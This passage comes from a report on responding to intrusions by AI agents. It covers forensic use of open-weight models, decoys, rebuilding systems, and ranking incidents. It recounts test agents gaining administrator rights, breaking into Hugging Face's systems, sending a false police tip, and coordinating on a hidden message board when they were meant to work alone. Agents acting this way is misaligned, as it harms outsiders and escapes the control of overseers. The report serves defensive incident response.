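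People at the debrief most often discussed whether a company should run its own open-weight model. Hosted models had refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, and the problem may get worse. OpenAI says stricter safeguards on its newest models may constrain some security testing (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

SANS advises most organisations to rent the computing for such a model rather than buy it, and to approve the contract in advance. It also recommends software that works with any model, so that organisations can switch models quickly. It suggests Protocol SIFT, a free framework that connects agents to more than 200 investigation tools, though SANS calls it a proof of concept. Renting is sensible for a small firm, but it sends stolen passwords and customer data to another company. Hugging Face avoided this by running its model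 in-house. A rental contract should cover confidentiality and confirm that the host will not filter attack data.

A good open-weight model may be nearly as capable as a hosted one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability. Its tests measured skill at attacking, so a company still needs to test its chosen model on saved logs with known answers. SANS also recommends checking the model for hidden behaviour, which Hugging Face had not yet done.

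A small firm needs to reserve little computing. A system that reads 10,000 tokens a second would take five hours to make ten passes over an 18-million-token log. A large developer or outside investigator needs a provider to promise a higher rate limit in writing. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That is 250 times as much as Wijk and colleagues used, but it was meant for building cyber defences in general.

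Decoys are false passwords or servers that a company can plant at little cost. Employees have no reason to touch them, so any use is suspicious, and an alert gives investigators an exact time and place to start. Hugging Face's team said it should have had decoys. SANS argues that an agent issuing thousands of commands would trigger a decoy within the first hour. That is plausible for agents that try everything, but SANS offers no test results.

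Staff also need to know whom to call. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox, and a named contact on each side could have prevented the delay. A company that uses AI services should have an emergency number for each developer. It should also have a request ready for the developer to preserve all transcripts from certain dates, list the network addresses its agents used, and identify which of the company's credentials appear in the transcripts. The company could also arrange in advance for the developer to lift its filters for named investigators.

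### Rebuilding before the investigation ends

Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, argues for rebuilding systems from clean copies rather than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. Lee helped write the post-mortem he is recommending, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason. His advice is strongest for ordinary servers that a company can recreate automatically. Suppose it takes six hours to check a machine for hidden programs and one hour to rebuild it. At $100 an hour, checking 100 machines costs $60,000 and may still miss something, while rebuilding them costs $10,000.

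The company can still investigate after a rebuild if it copies the disks first. Storing copies of one hundred 200-gigabyte disks would cost about $400 a month. The company will probably need them, because a rebuild does not show what the intruder took or whom the company must notify.

A rebuild may also leave the cause in place. OpenAI says it replaced its package store in early July and blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights, but agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests resuming. Replacing the store could not remove whatever the agents' model had learned from the earlier board during training.

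After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI again started rebuilding before it fully understood what had happened. This time it also blocked ExploitGym from running and at first cut off all outbound network access for the research workloads. This approach is better because a company can rebuild machines before it knows why an intrusion happened, but it should not restart the activity that caused the intrusion until it does.

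### Choosing which incidents to investigate

Suppose a large developer's monitors flag 200 incidents a year. Investigating each at $142,000 would cost $28.4 million. Two hours of reading per incident would cost $40,000 in total and should be enough to rank most of them. An incident deserves a higher place if:

- an agent or intruder may still have access;
- an affected outsider does not know about it;
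- the same model or test is still in use;
- important records will soon disappear;
- agents did something that their developer thought they could not do;
- the findings could change a decision, such as whether to release a model.

By these criteria, the Medicare breach would rank high, because the agency did not know about it and its logs might not last. The false tip to the Philadelphia police called for immediate notice but probably not a long investigation, since one transcript and the website's records explained most of it.

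Damage so far is a poor basis for ranking incidents to investigate. When OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the port sweep of 27 June, they had no sign of harm to outsiders. But they had seen agents use a message board when they were meant to work alone, which was a good reason to look further. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems 14 days later.

Because early rankings can be wrong, a developer should also fully investigate a few low-ranked incidents chosen at random. If 10 of 200 low-ranked incidents are serious, a random sample of 10 has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 has an 81% chance. If the sample includes a serious case, the developer can work out which warning sign was missed in the first reading and search the remaining incidents for it.
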